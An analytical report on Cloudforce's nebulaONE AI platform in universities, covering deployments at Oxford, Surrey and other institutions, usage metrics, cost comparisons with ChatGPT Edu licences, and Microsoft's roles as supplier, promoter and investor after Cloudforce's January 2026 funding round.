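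London Business School's own *LBS launches new Data Science and AI Initiative* confirms that the school introduced the app in 2025. The app offers several models and lets users build custom chatbots. The school had become an academic partner of OpenAI the year before, so here too nebulaONE joined other AI tools.

Attias's praise for the platform is Cloudforce's best-known British reference, but he was working for the company within six months of giving it. By December 2025 he was its vice president for the EU and UK. He may have joined because he liked the product. The school also signed a "Development Partnership" that gave it a say in future features.

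An announcement by the University of Surrey (2025) gives his new job title. The university gave all its staff access to the platform that month, under the name My AI Surrey, and planned to promote the tools to students from February 2026. It had first tried the platform in its business school and several administrative departments, and it called this pilot successful without saying how it judged success.

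The University of Lincoln (2025) announced its partnership in October. Lincoln used nebulaONE to build an assistant for its public website, whose users would presumably include applicants and other visitors. The university had already written its own tool, Newton, for finding policies, and also used ChatGPT and Copilot.

### Oxford's delayed pilot

Cloudforce's customer list includes the University of Oxford, whose Saïd Business School was using nebulaONE by the end of 2025, though the university as a whole had not started. Oxford's *Piloting Cloudforce nebulaONE® AI platform* invited staff to apply for a wider trial by November 28, with introductory sessions planned for December. The start then slipped to February 2026, according to Oxford's *Projects and pilots*, which describes a trial "with a small pool of staff" running until the end of the academic year.

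Cloudforce already cited Oxford in its November 12 announcement as one of the institutions that had seen the benefits of AI "firsthand." At that point, it could only have meant Oxford's business school.

By then Oxford already had other AI tools. In September 2025 it had given ChatGPT Edu to all staff and students, after a 12-month pilot of OpenAI's business version. It had also tested Microsoft 365 Copilot with 500 people for a year and Gemini Pro with 240 people for six months, according to the University of Oxford's *2025 in Review*. Compared with these tools, NebulaONE's likeliest attractions were the choice of models and the ability to build agents that people outside the university might also use.

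The results of the University of Oxford's nebulaONE pilot are not public, but the university has published several results from its Gemini pilot. In that trial, 73 percent said Gemini helped them work more effectively, and 85 percent saw what the university called "measurable productivity gains." These are weak measures, since people who volunteer to test a tool often expect to like it.

The pilot does not seem to have led to a general release. The University of Oxford's *Generative AI Tools*, a comparison table the university no longer maintains, lists nebulaONE as "Pilot in progress." Every other platform in the table had a "Confidential" rating from the university's security assessment, while nebulaONE's rating was "Coming Soon." On its page about the pilot, the university also warned staff that some models, such as Anthropic's, might not yet have full enterprise agreements, and told them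 to check before entering highly sensitive data.

In November 2026, the University of Oxford's *Generative AI at Oxford* listed ChatGPT Edu, Copilot, Gemini and Google's notebook tool as the tools the university currently provided. It did not mention nebulaONE. Oxford would probably have named the platform there if it had adopted it for everyone, but some departments may still use it, and the full list for staff is behind a login.

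The business school seems to have gone further. In Cambridge Spark's *How Oxford Said Business School is Deploying AI* (2026), Mark Bramwell, the school's chief digital and information officer, described a policy of offering several AI tools. Use of some of them had far exceeded the school's forecasts. The article does not name the tools, so it is unclear whether nebulaONE was among the popular ones.

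### Access, accounts, monthly use and learning

When a university turns on a campus login, everyone allowed to use the chatbot has access, whether or not they have used it. The number of accounts opened is smaller because it includes only people who have signed in at least once. Monthly use is a better guide to whether people find the service worth returning to, because the number of accounts opened never falls, even if everyone loses interest.

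Suppose a college gives a chatbot to 10,000 students. By spring, 2,000 have signed in at least once, and 600 use it in March. The college could truthfully advertise any of these numbers, depending on what it chose to measure.

Landon Block, a political science student at Cal Poly San Luis Obispo, told the Los Angeles Times (2026) that he had used his university ChatGPT account just once, while friends in technical subjects consistently used AI to help them write code. A count of accounts would treat Block and his friends the same, but a count of monthly users would include him only in the month he used his account.

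These numbers don't measure whether students learned more. A student may hand in a better essay because the chatbot explained the argument or because it wrote part of the essay. To find out whether students learned more, a teacher could give the chatbot to only some sections of a course, then test everyone without it. Purtilo could similarly compare how well students with and without practice interviews understood what their real customers wanted. None of the universities here has reported such a comparison for nebulaONE.

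The published figures on access and use are thin:

| Institution | Who had access | People who had ever used it | Monthly use |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCLA Anderson | Number not given | Not reported | Up 485 percent in one month, with no starting number |
| Case Western Reserve | Whole campus | Not reported | Not reported |
| Cal State Fullerton | All students, faculty and staff | Not reported | Not reported |
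| University of Maryland | All students, faculty and staff | At least 3,600 students (9 percent) | Not reported |
| London Business School | 6,000 people | Not reported | Not reported |
| University of Surrey | All staff, with promotion to students planned for 2026 | Not reported | Not reported |

Better figures would not be hard to produce, since nebulaONE already logs each person's use. The University of Manchester had such figures when it decided to give Microsoft 365 Copilot to 65,000 students and staff. In its pilot, 90 percent of people with licenses started using Copilot within 30 days, and about half used it several times a week, according to Workplace Journal's *University of Manchester gives all students and staff access to Microsoft 365* (2026). Figures like these are useful to a buyer, although use across a whole university would probably be lower than in a pilot.

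Cloudforce's "millions" refers to people with access to the platform. In a November 2025 headline, the company put the number of students at more than 3 million, an average of about 35,000 at each of 85 institutions. That average is a little less than Maryland's student body and almost six times the number covered at London Business School. The total is possible, particularly if it includes large school systems and every student who could log in.

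If only 9 percent of those students had tried the platform, as at Maryland, it would have about 270,000 users. Maryland may not be typical, so the true number could be well above or below that. In the Partner of the Year announcement, Sharaf said the real story was "the tangible outcomes," including personalized learning and faster research, but the announcement included no measurements of either.

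### Medical research and patient care

Cloudforce says its customers include academic medical centers and that it serves "healthcare professionals." That term could include surgeons, statisticians and billing staff, who would use AI for very different things.

The most detailed evidence is Microsoft's September 2025 case study of an unnamed academic organization that runs clinical trials. The organization has more than 130 faculty and nearly 1,000 support staff. It has enrolled more than 2 million patients over its history, which indicates its size but not how many patients nebulaONE has affected.

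The project began with a datathon, a short data-analysis competition run by another team at the same medical school and sponsored in part by Cloudforce. Cloudforce's staff showed participants how to build agents that could analyze data quickly. One of the winners had no engineering background, which Cloudforce took as proof that the product was easy to use.

This evidence is encouraging but limited. Microsoft does not describe the winner's data or her question. It also does not say whether anyone checked her results by another method, or whether other participants tried the same thing and failed. A fairer test would be to give a group of researchers the same problem, let half of them use nebulaONE, and compare their speed and mistakes.

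The work went beyond the datathon. Officials at the research organization agreed on a plan with Cloudforce and had the platform installed for their staff, with some of the funding from Microsoft. The staff could then build agents to find documents, compile data and give answers with citations.

It is much less clear what they built. Microsoft writes that teams were "exploring" two further uses, improving patient recruitment for trials and drafting grant proposals, but doesn't describe a finished agent for either. Its case study quotes only people who work for Cloudforce, and the only result it quantifies is the five-week installation, which was Cloudforce's work rather than the researchers'. Microsoft promises in the title that AI will "accelerate their work," but doesn't report how long any research task took before or after the installation.

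The University of Maryland, Baltimore, which trains many of the state's doctors, nurses and pharmacists, is further evidence of interest from medical campuses. Its AI toolkit lists nebulaONE for building agents and connecting them to internal databases, labels it "Level 2 - Confidential" and describes it as a secure environment for highly sensitive data. Staff have to request access from the software licensing office, so the deployment looks more selective than a chatbot for everyone. The listing does not mention use in patient care or how many people have a license.

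Case Western Reserve University takes a stricter position on the same software. In *AI*, a guide to its free services, the university warns that CWRU AI "does not meet regulatory requirements, such as HIPAA" and tells people not to use it for regulated data. It gives the same warning about Gemini, Copilot and Zoom's AI features, so the cause may be how the university set up its general services rather than nebulaONE itself. Cloudforce says the platform enables HIPAA compliance, but a hospital cannot assume from this that a particular installation is ready for patient records.

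Permission to enter sensitive data also doesn't show that the software can help treat patients. If an agent makes a mistake in a grant proposal, the researcher can correct it before submitting the proposal. A mistake in a data analysis is more serious, but colleagues and reviewers usually have some time to find it. A nurse who asks about a drug dose may act on the answer within minutes. Before relying on an agent for that, a hospital would want to know how often it was wrong on real cases, how often staff noticed the errors, and whether patients did better or worse.

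No account published by the end of 2025 describes a clinician using nebulaONE to treat a patient. In an example published in 2026, Harding described an agent that a hospital could build for nurses and operating theatres, but did not report that any hospital had built one.

Recruiting patients for trials falls somewhere in between. Suppose a trial needs adults with diabetes and healthy kidneys, and an agent searches the hospital's records for them. If it suggests someone with kidney disease, a doctor should catch the error when checking eligibility. But if it misses a suitable patient because the kidney test is in a scanned letter from another hospital, nobody may look at that record again. The patient would lose the chance to take part, and the hospital would learn of such mistakes only if someone regularly checked a sample of the records the agent had passed over.

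## What the platform costs compared with licences for each user

A university that runs nebulaONE pays Microsoft for the tokens that models read and write, and for the Azure services that store conversations and search documents. It also pays Cloudforce for support, and must pay the employees who manage accounts, build official agents and help users. A university that buys ChatGPT Edu has usually paid OpenAI a fixed price per person instead, though OpenAI changed that pricing in July 2026.

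The platform is usually cheaper when many people use it moderately. Licences tend to be cheaper for a university that needs only a few or can get a large bulk discount.

### Support fees and other fixed costs

Support prices appear in Cloudforce's *nebulaONE.ai Support Services*, a listing on Microsoft's online marketplace. In April 2026 they were:

| Plan | Monthly price | What the customer gets |
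|---|---|---|
| Basic | $2,499 | Weekly software updates, a user forum, and replies within four business hours on weekdays |
| Premier | $4,999 | Everything in Basic, plus the customer's own branding, replies within two business hours, after-hours support, and four hours of training and adoption help a month |
| Enterprise | On request | Everything in Premier, plus faster replies, telephone support, eight hours of training and management of the Azure infrastructure |

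Basic costs about $30,000 a year and Premier about $60,000. Cloudforce's business hours are 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. Eastern time, which is normally 2 p.m. to 10 p.m. in London. A British university that wants help in the morning would therefore need at least Premier.

The listing has no separate price for the software, and every plan includes updates, so the support fee may be how Cloudforce charges for nebulaONE itself. These are advertised prices, and actual contracts may differ.

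Azure charges are extra. *Design predictable usage-based billing for AI apps and agents* (Colon, 2026), Microsoft's advice to companies that sell through its marketplace, describes a similar split for one type of product, in which the seller charges for managing the software and Azure bills separately for the infrastructure. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service pricing overview* lists separate charges for searching files, storing the search index and running code. It is unclear which of these services nebulaONE uses, but a university with many document-based agents will probably pay more than one with a plain chatbot.

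### A worked example for 20,000 people

A simple formula gives the monthly bill:

**monthly cost = fixed fees + active users × tokens per user × price per token**

The price per token is an average, because the tokens a model writes (output) cost more than those it reads (input).

Microsoft charges $2 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens for GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model meant for everyday work. Suppose a typical exchange has 500 output tokens and 2,000 input tokens, which cover the question, the agent's instructions and some earlier conversation. The input costs 0.4 cents and the output 0.6 cents, for a total of one cent, or an average of $4 per million tokens.

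Suppose a campus of 20,000 people pays $5,000 a month for Premier support, $3,000 for other Azure services and $12,000 for staff, not counting the training and help that any chatbot would need. Its fixed costs are then $20,000 a month.

At low use, 2,000 people are active, or 10 percent of the campus. Each has 50 exchanges a month, which is 125,000 tokens:

$20,000 + (2,000 × 125,000 × $4 ÷ 1,000,000) = $21,000

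At high use, 12,000 people are active and each has 300 exchanges, or 750,000 tokens:

$20,000 + (12,000 × 750,000 × $4 ÷ 1,000,000) = $56,000

The campus uses 36 times as many tokens in the second case, but its bill is less than three times as high. The cost per active user falls from $10.50 to $4.67, while the cost per person with access rises from $1.05 to $2.80.

The choice of model can matter even more. The table repeats the calculation for four OpenAI models at Azure's standard prices, using StorageReview for GPT-6 Astra:

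| Model | Input / output price per million tokens | Cost of one exchange | Monthly bill, low use | Monthly bill, high use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 / $1.20 | 0.1 cents | $20,100 | $23,600 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $2 / $12 | 1 cent | $21,000 | $56,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $5 / $30 | 2.5 cents | $22,500 | $110,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | 4.5 cents | $24,500 | $182,000 |

The table probably understates the cost of the stronger models, which often write out long reasoning before they answer. Prices also change quickly. OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80 percent on July 30, 2026, according to *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on its developer forum. Microsoft then offered Sol at $4 and $20 from September 1 through at least the end of November.

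Daily limits only partly protect the university from the cost of its heaviest users. Someone who used a million tokens every day, which is probably the limit at Maryland, would cost about $120 a month on Terra.

### When a license becomes cheaper

Some universities buy licenses only for people who ask for them. UC Davis' price for a ChatGPT Edu license fell from $240 to $144 a year, or $12 a month, according to the university's *New ChatGPT Edu Agreement Offers Expanded Features, Lower Cost, New Terms*. At low use, 2,000 licenses at that price would cost the example campus $24,000 a month, slightly more than the $21,000 it would pay for the platform on Terra.

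The two options cost the same at about 1,740 active users. With fewer users, licences are cheaper because the university doesn't pay for anyone else. At high use, 12,000 licences would cost $144,000, more than twice as much as the platform.

Other universities buy access for everyone at a much lower price per person. The University of Colorado agreed to pay $2 million a year for up to 100,000 people, according to Axios' *CU signs $2M OpenAI deal for ChatGPT access* (2026). If all 100,000 places are used, that is $20 per person a year, or about $1.67 a month. At the same rate, the example campus would pay about $33,300 a month.

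After paying the platform's fixed fees, the campus could spend $13,300 a month on tokens before the platform cost more than the bulk license. On Terra, this would buy 1.33 million exchanges. If half the campus were active, each active user could have about 133 exchanges a month, or between four and five a day.

On Luna, each user could have about 1,330 exchanges a month before the platform cost as much as a licence, so it would almost certainly stay cheaper. On GPT-6 Astra, each user could have only about 30, or one a day. But ChatGPT Edu also limits use of the strongest models, so a campus that wanted Astra for everything could not assume that the bulk price would cover it.

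A campus of 20,000 might not get Colorado's rate, but a larger system could get a much lower one. The University of California signed a one-year, $1.2 million agreement with OpenAI in November 2026, according to Daily Bruin's *UC signs deal with OpenAI to expand AI access, lower costs* (2026). The agreement covers more than 300,000 students and 265,000 employees, according to Faisal's *University of California Gives 300,000 Students Free ChatGPT and Codex* (2026). That would be about $2.12 per person a year, or 18 cents a month.

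At 18 cents, access for 20,000 people would cost about $3,500 a month. Premier support alone costs more than that, so no cut in token prices could make nebulaONE cheaper. But the 18-cent price is so low that it may not cover heavy use of advanced features. Campuses previously bought both licenses and usage credits themselves, and it is unclear how much they will still have to buy.

### Long conversations and agents

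The examples so far assume short exchanges. Suppose a student asks 20 questions of 200 tokens each and gets 500-token answers. In 20 separate chats, this would cost about 13 cents on Terra. In one long chat, the cost would rise to about 39 cents if the platform sent the whole conversation each time, because the model would process 137,000 input tokens instead of 4,000.

Azure reduces this cost with prompt caching, which discounts text that a model has recently processed. Terra's cached input costs $0.20 per million tokens instead of $2, although first saving the text costs $2.50. If caching worked perfectly, the long chat would cost about 18 cents. Very long requests can also cost more per token. For GPT-6 Astra, the input price then rises from $10 to $20 per million tokens and the output price from $50 to $75.

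An agent may call a model several times before it replies, perhaps once to decide what to search for, again to read the results and a third time to check whether it needs more. Each call can include the agent's instructions, descriptions of its tools and everything it has found so far. If an agent makes six calls, each with 10,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, its reply costs about 16 cents on Terra, or 16 times as much as an ordinary exchange.

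A few such agents can therefore raise the total bill substantially. If one exchange in ten on the high-use campus went to this agent, the monthly total would rise from $56,000 to about $109,000, even with the same number of users and questions.

Colon recommends that software sellers set caps and warn customers before they reach the limit, for example at 80 percent of their allowance. This seems sensible for universities too, since the person who builds an agent often doesn't see the bill.

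### Imperial College London's dAIsy

Imperial College London built its own platform, dAIsy, which also gives users a choice of models. Felix, the student newspaper, obtained the platform's costs through a Freedom of Information request. According to Felix's *How much are students using dAIsy, six months on?* (2026), Imperial spends about £24,000 a month, with £15,500 going to technical maintenance and £8,500 to staff.

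dAIsy costs £7.40 for each of the roughly 3,250 people who use it each month, or £0.75 for each of the 32,000 people with access. Both figures are correct, but the second makes dAIsy look almost ten times cheaper. If that monthly number of users is typical, another 5,250 people had tried the service by early April without becoming regular users.

Building dAIsy cost about £40,000 before its release in September 2025. That is a little over $50,000, well above the price of a year of Cloudforce's Basic support but somewhat below a year of Premier. A university with good programmers could reasonably question whether it needs to buy a gateway, but it would have to keep those programmers to maintain the software. Imperial's £8,500 a month for staff comes to more than £100,000 a year.

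Use was light, with just over 100,000 conversations in the first six or seven months, or about five a month for each active user. Each conversation cost Imperial roughly £1.60, including about £1 in technical costs. Most chatbot conversations use only a few cents' worth of tokens, so much of the technical bill was probably for servers, storage and other services that Imperial would need even if nobody logged in. A small group of heavy users could also account for some of the technical costs, although Imperial limits the tokens each person and each agent can use in a day.

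The example's $3,000 a month for other Azure services may be too low, judging by Imperial's bill. If the campus of 20,000 had technical costs like Imperial's, roughly $20,000 a month, its monthly bill at low use would be about $37,000 instead of $21,000. A bulk licence at Colorado's price would then be cheaper even if hardly anyone used the platform. However, Imperial uses different software, which may need more or less computing than nebulaONE.

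### California State University's ChatGPT contract

California State University's first contract with OpenAI cost nearly $17 million for 18 months, a figure that is easy to misread as a price for half a million people over the whole period. Public records in LAist's *Inside Cal State's big $17 million bet on ChatGPT for all* show two separate payments, which add up to $16.9 million. The system renewed the contract in May 2026, before the first term ended:

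| Period | Payment | Users covered | Cost per user per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to June 2025 | $1.9 million | 40,000 | $7.92 |
| July 2025 to June 2026 | $15 million | 500,000 | $2.50 |
| Three years from July 2026 | $13 million a year | 675,000 | $1.60 |

Dividing $16.9 million by 500,000 people and 18 months gives $1.88 per person per month, which is too low because most of those people were not covered for the first six months. Garza reported in the student newspaper Mustang News that campuses got free access on April 28, 2025, and that the chancellor's office would pay for the next 18 months, which would have been until October 2026. But The Orion, another student newspaper, gives the contract dates as January 2025 to June 2026, which match the payments.

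Cal State has more than 470,000 students and 63,000 employees, according to Local News Matters (2026). That is about 533,000 people, slightly more than the 500,000 places in the contract. *CSU system renews $39M OpenAI contract* (Torres, 2026) reports that about 47 percent of students and staff had activated their accounts since the first contract. That is roughly 250,000 accounts, so Cal State paid about $5 a month per activated account in the contract's final year.

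The fairest figure to compare with Cal State's is Imperial's cost for each person who had ever used dAIsy, which was £2.82 a month, or a little under $4. This is less than Cal State paid, even though Imperial's figure includes staff costs and Cal State's covers only the contract. But the difference is small, and some Cal State students may have opened an account and never asked a question. Without monthly figures from Cal State, nobody can tell which university paid less for regular use.

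Cal State bought licenses for everyone partly because its richer campuses were already making their own deals. Ed Clark, the system's chief information officer, told LAist in *Why did the CSU spend millions on ChatGPT amid a budget crisis?* that a student or lecturer at "the wrong campus" would otherwise have gone without a license. He also said that Cal State had wanted a short first contract term in case something better came along.

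In the end, Cal State renewed with OpenAI for a longer term. The new contract lets the university cancel each year with notice, and students can keep their accounts for up to a year after they graduate, according to LAist's *CSU renews contract with OpenAI, meaning three more years of ChatGPT*. Graduates probably account for some of the increase from 500,000 users to 675,000. The annual payment fell by 13 percent and the price per user by 36 percent. The new price is about $2.03 per person a month if only the 533,000 current students and employees are counted.

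A Cal State spokesperson said the new price per subscriber was "substantially lower than the price offered by any other vendor." She did not publish the other offers. Michigan Public's *This big university system is embracing AI* (2026) describes the first contract as "no-bid," meaning Cal State awarded it without a competition.

Cal State renewed the contract while facing $144 million in budget cuts. In January, faculty members had delivered a petition to cancel it, arguing that OpenAI had not designed ChatGPT Edu for education. Nik Janos and Zach Justus, two professors at Chico State, defended the contract, writing that some students would otherwise have to use the limited free version, which protects their data less. Hyson (2026) reported in *SDSU students call on university system to cancel contract with OpenAI* that students at San Diego State were still protesting in October.

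### OpenAI's move to credits

On July 1, 2026, OpenAI changed how it bills universities for ChatGPT Edu. Basic features still come with each license, but stronger models and agents use up credits. The University of Maryland, which offers ChatGPT Edu alongside TerpAI, responded with four plans. They appear in the University of Maryland's *UMD ChatGPT Edu Billing & Usage Guide*:

| Plan | Monthly price | Credits included |
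|---|---|---|
| Standard | $30 | 500 |
| Power | $100 | 2,250 |
| Max | $200 | 4,750 |
| Ultra | $400 | 9,750 |

All four prices work out to $10 for the license plus 4 cents per credit. A message to the reasoning model uses 10 credits, or 40 cents, and a message to ChatGPT's agent uses 30, or $1.20. A Standard user could send 50 reasoning messages a month or about 16 messages to the agent. Unused credits do not carry over to the next month.

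For Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the number of credits charged depends on the tokens used. In Maryland's example, a million input tokens cost 125 credits and a million output tokens cost 750. At 4 cents a credit, that is $5 and $30, the same as Azure's standard prices for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the license gives no discount on this kind of work over paying for tokens directly.

The new billing makes the pricing of a license much more like nebulaONE's, with a fixed fee and a charge that rises with use. Someone who asks simple questions will hardly notice the change. A researcher who runs coding agents all day may cost many times as much as a colleague with the same license. Michigan State University's *Best Practices for Credit Usage in ChatGPT Edu* advises using cheaper models for routine coding.

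Universities have handled the risk differently. Maryland requires a financial reviewer to approve any move to a more expensive plan. The University of Connecticut kept its price at $236 a year and gave each user 60 credits a week, enough for six reasoning messages at Maryland's rates. According to UConn ITS's *ChatGPT Edu Renewals and Pricing*, users on the basic plan who run out of credits must wait until the next week or use the included models, while those on the other plan can pay for extra use.

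According to OpenAI's *Flexible pricing for the Enterprise, Edu, and Business plans*, a university's limit on extra spending starts at "No limit." If the university doesn't change this, people may be able to continue after the shared credits run out, and the university could get an unexpected bill from OpenAI for the excess. An administrator can set the limit to zero.

OpenAI has since gone further for California's state agencies, which can use ChatGPT Enterprise with no fee per user and pay half price for usage, Constantin (2026) reported on December 4 in *OpenAI follows Anthropic with a discounted ChatGPT deal for California*. A similar offer to universities would remove one of nebulaONE's main price advantages, since a campus would no longer pay for people who rarely log in. Cloudforce could cut its support fees in response, but it does not set token prices.

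## The January 2026 round and Microsoft's several roles

Cloudforce raised $10 million in its January 2026 round from investors led by Owl Ventures and including M12. This account does not draw on an announcement of the deal, and the basic terms don't include the share price or the size of the investors' stake.

### How a priced round works

In a priced round, the company and its investors agree on the company's value and use it to set the price of new shares. Carta's *Pre-money vs. post-money valuations* defines the pre-money valuation as the company's worth before the investment and the post-money valuation as that amount plus the new cash.

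Suppose a company has 8 million shares and a pre-money valuation of $40 million, so each share costs $5. (The figures are invented, and Cloudforce's may be very different.) Investors put in $10 million and receive 2 million new shares. The company now has 10 million shares and a post-money valuation of $50 million, and the new investors own 20 percent. A founder with 6 million shares still has all of them, but the founder's stake falls from 75 percent to 60 percent.

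The $10 million would buy 25 percent of the company only if the $40 million valuation already included the new cash. AngelList's *Pre-Money Valuation* advises investors to listen closely for whether a founder is using a pre-money or post-money valuation. The percentage depends on the ratio of investment to valuation, so a much smaller round can sell the same share of a company. In Holloway's *Dilution From Selling Priced Shares to Investors*, $250,000 at a pre-money valuation of $1 million also buys 20 percent.

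Investors usually ask for preferred shares, which carry rights that ordinary shares lack. One is a liquidation preference, which lets them take their money back first if someone buys the company. If the invented company sold for $20 million, a 20 percent stake would be worth $4 million, but with a simple preference the investors would take $10 million and leave the rest to everyone else. If it sold for $100 million, they would do better to give up the preference and take their 20 percent.

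At list prices, $10 million would buy a year of Cloudforce's Premier support for about 167 customers, nearly twice the number of institutions the company said it had in November 2025. This comparison gives a sense of scale but is not an estimate of revenue, because Cloudforce has not published what its customers actually pay.

### Microsoft as supplier, promoter, customer, investor and rival

Microsoft's most important role is supplying the cloud. Each question to a model on Azure adds a token charge to the bill that the university pays Microsoft directly. Anthropic, rather than Microsoft, presumably bills for requests that use an Anthropic key.

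The example campus of 20,000 people in the discussion of costs pays Cloudforce $5,000 a month for Premier support at both low and high use. It pays Microsoft $4,000 a month at low use, including $1,000 for tokens, and $39,000 at high use. Much of Microsoft's revenue isn't profit because it has to run the data centers, but it still gains more than Cloudforce when a campus that already has the software starts using it heavily.

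Azure charges give Microsoft a reason to promote nebulaONE whether or not it owns shares in Cloudforce. If M12 had invested $2 million of the $10 million in the hypothetical round, it would own 4 percent of the company. Five campuses with high use would pay Microsoft more than $2 million in Azure charges in one year.

Microsoft promotes the product. It published a datasheet with Cloudforce and ends its article on AI in higher education by sending readers to it. The article also advertises Cloudforce's workshops and training. Cloudforce, in turn, often co-sponsors Microsoft's hackathons. According to JillArmourMicrosoft, some of Cloudforce's contacts with new university customers came from those events.

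Microsoft has also been a Cloudforce customer. When Cloudforce hired Lee Wang in October 2025, it described itself as "a Microsoft Supplier of the Year for 2024," and Microsoft's article uses almost the same words. The label seems to come from a prize called "Showstopper of the Year: Commitment to Community," which Cloudforce (2024) announced in March of that year, while KPMG (2024) won the prize for Supplier of the Year.

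The community award was still an achievement for a small company, as Microsoft has more than 58,000 suppliers and KPMG was also a finalist. According to Procurement Magazine's *What are the Microsoft Supplier Prestige Awards?*, Cloudforce won it for workshops, internships and mentoring for students and job seekers. Microsoft ran the awards through its purchasing department (Microsoft, 2024). The award did not assess nebulaONE, so it deserves little weight in a university's choice of software.

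Finally, Microsoft competes with Cloudforce by selling Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for the office software that many universities already have. If a university chooses Copilot over nebulaONE, Microsoft sells licenses instead of tokens, and Cloudforce earns nothing.

### Research on corporate venture money

Companies often invest in potential competitors. *Financial Contracting with Strategic Investors* (Masulis and Nahata, 2013) studied 273 pairs, each made up of a corporate investor and a start-up that went public between 1996 and 2001. It counted the investor's parent as a potential competitor if the parent and the start-up shared any of the most detailed product codes in a directory with more than 3,000 codes. In 45 percent of the pairs, they did. Microsoft would probably count as a potential competitor of Cloudforce by this method, even though Cloudforce also depends on Microsoft's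 cloud.

The start-ups seem to have understood the risk. When an investor competed with them rather than selling complementary products, they gave it fewer board seats, kept more seats for their own managers, and got a higher price for their shares. Corporate investors received a board seat in about 70 percent of the deals they led, while traditional venture firms almost always received one when they led. Owl, a financial investor, led Cloudforce's round and would normally have negotiated the terms, which gives some protection against Microsoft's other interests. But the study's sample includes only companies that reached the stock market, so it may leave out the start-ups that corporate investors harmed most.

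On average, corporate investment seems to help performance a little. *The performance effects of corporate venture capital* (Haslanger, Lehmann and Seitz, 2022) combined 32 studies with 105,950 observations and found a correlation of 0.094 between the two, so corporate investment accounts for less than 1 percent of the variation in performance. The correlation was significant for strategic measures such as patent citations and new products, but not for financial ones. More than half of the studies measured the investors' performance, so the average is a weak guide for a founder deciding whether to take the money.

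In the Strategic Management Society's *Dumb money or smart money?*, another review of earlier studies, Peiyuan Huang and Ravi Madhavan reached a somewhat different result. They found that start-ups with corporate investors gained financially and were more likely to end in a successful sale or stock market listing. But the start-ups seemed to lose ground technologically, perhaps because they could not stop the investors from using their ideas.

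Zhou (2023), in *Corporate Venture Capital and Startup Survival*, studied start-ups that gained a nearby corporate fund because the fund's parent had merged with or bought another company. With a fund nearby, start-ups raised their next round at a 3 percent higher rate and reached a successful exit at a 7 percent higher rate. The gains are modest, but the start-ups had not caused these deals, so the result is less likely to reflect investors choosing start-ups that were already likely to succeed.

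The timing of corporate investment seems to matter more than these averages suggest. In *Two Faces of Early Corporate Venture Capital Funding*, Kim and Park (2017) followed 473 American technology start-ups. Those that took corporate money in their first three years later produced about 3.2 patents a year, against 0.5 for those with only independent investors. But they were 63 percent less likely to go public, and the harm was greater for first-time founders. Kim and Park suggest that corporate investors push young companies toward research at the expense of other work, and have little reason to want them to go public.

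Cloudforce was more than a decade old when M12 invested, so the warning about young companies may not apply. But its first customers had been using nebulaONE for only about two years, and Cloudforce had only recently learned much of what it knew about running a product business.

In *Dancing with the Giants* (2024), Daisy Wang used a database of 62,065 start-ups and sorted the results by funding round instead of age. Corporate funds may choose companies that would have done well anyway, which makes their effect hard to measure. To account for this, Wang used changes in the parent company's cash flow from businesses unrelated to the start-up. A good year in one of those businesses can give the fund more to invest without making the start-up any better.

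Corporate money had the worst results before a Series A, when it made failure more likely and a stock market listing less likely. After Series C, it made a listing more likely. In rounds A to C, which would include Cloudforce's, it had no significant effect on failure, listings or acquisitions in general. It only made the investor's parent company significantly more likely to buy the start-up. Such purchases were still rare, occurring in about 3 percent of the pairs in which a corporate fund had invested.

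These effects are implausibly large, so their direction is more useful than their size. Wang's main estimate, taken literally, means that corporate money raises the chance of going public by 287 percentage points, which is impossible. Wang found smaller benefits when the fund was among the most active investors in an industry. Haslanger and colleagues list Microsoft among the most active corporate investors overall, although M12 may be less prominent in education software.

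The newest evidence also suggests that corporate investors bring publicity. Berger, Calligaris and colleagues (2026) found in *Corporate venture capital and start-up innovation in the digital age* that start-ups with corporate money received more patent citations than similar start-ups with traditional venture capital. Other companies were also more likely to buy them, though the corporate investor itself rarely did. The OECD's summary of the research, *What is corporate venture capital and why does it matter?* (2026), covers 240 corporate investment programs and more than 44,000 start-ups. Citations rose even for patents the start-ups had filed before the investment, so at least part of the increase came from greater attention to their earlier work.

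The start-ups also filed fewer new patents after the investment, especially when the investor was a highly digital company. This contradicts Kim and Park's finding on early investments, which came from an older group of start-ups. One of the OECD's explanations is that start-ups adapt their work to the investor's products and pursue fewer independent ideas. Patents may matter less to Cloudforce than to a chip designer, but Cloudforce has already fitted its product closely to Microsoft's.

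### Sales help and dependence on Azure

Park and Steensma (2012) argue in *When does corporate venture capital add value for new ventures?* that corporate investment is most useful when a start-up needs something specialized that the investor already has. They also warn that close ties to one investor can make it harder to work with others. Cloudforce fits the first description well because it needs Azure and benefits from Microsoft's contacts at universities. But it had both before M12 invested, so the investment probably added less than the partnership with Microsoft as a whole.

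Approval from a large technology company can help a small one sell. *Digital Platforms* (Ceccagnoli, Forman and colleagues, 2014) describes research on small software companies before and after SAP, a large maker of business software, certified that their products worked with its own. After certification, the companies had higher sales and were more likely to go public. Companies that were about to grow may also have been more likely to seek certification, so SAP's approval may not explain the whole gain.

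M12's investment could reassure a university that worries about depending on a supplier as small as Cloudforce. But Microsoft's recommendation of Cloudforce is not independent advice, because Microsoft earns money when the university uses Azure and, since January 2026, has also had a financial interest in Cloudforce's success.

SAP also didn't promise its partners that it would stay out of their markets. SAP wrote on its website, "nor can we guarantee that we won't offer competing solutions." The companies that gained most from certification had strong patents, copyrights or trademarks, which made them harder to copy.

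A smaller company that relies on a larger one's platform can end up competing with the platform's owner. Zhu and Liu (2018) found in *Competing with complementors* that Amazon was more likely to start selling products in areas where independent sellers on its site had succeeded. The affected sellers were then less inclined to grow. Amazon was less likely to enter areas where growth took sellers a lot of work. Cloudforce's engineers spend weeks on some nebulaONE installations, which makes the product more expensive to sell but may also make the business less attractive for Microsoft to enter.

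Competition from a platform's owner doesn't always hurt. *Does Platform Owner's Entry Crowd Out Innovation?* examined 6,620 apps after Google released its own photo app for Android in 2015. Makers of affected apps became 9.6 percent more likely to release a major update, apparently because Google's entry drew more attention to photo apps. Copilot might similarly persuade more universities to pay for AI. But more updates don't necessarily mean more revenue, and a university that already pays for Copilot has less need for a second tool.

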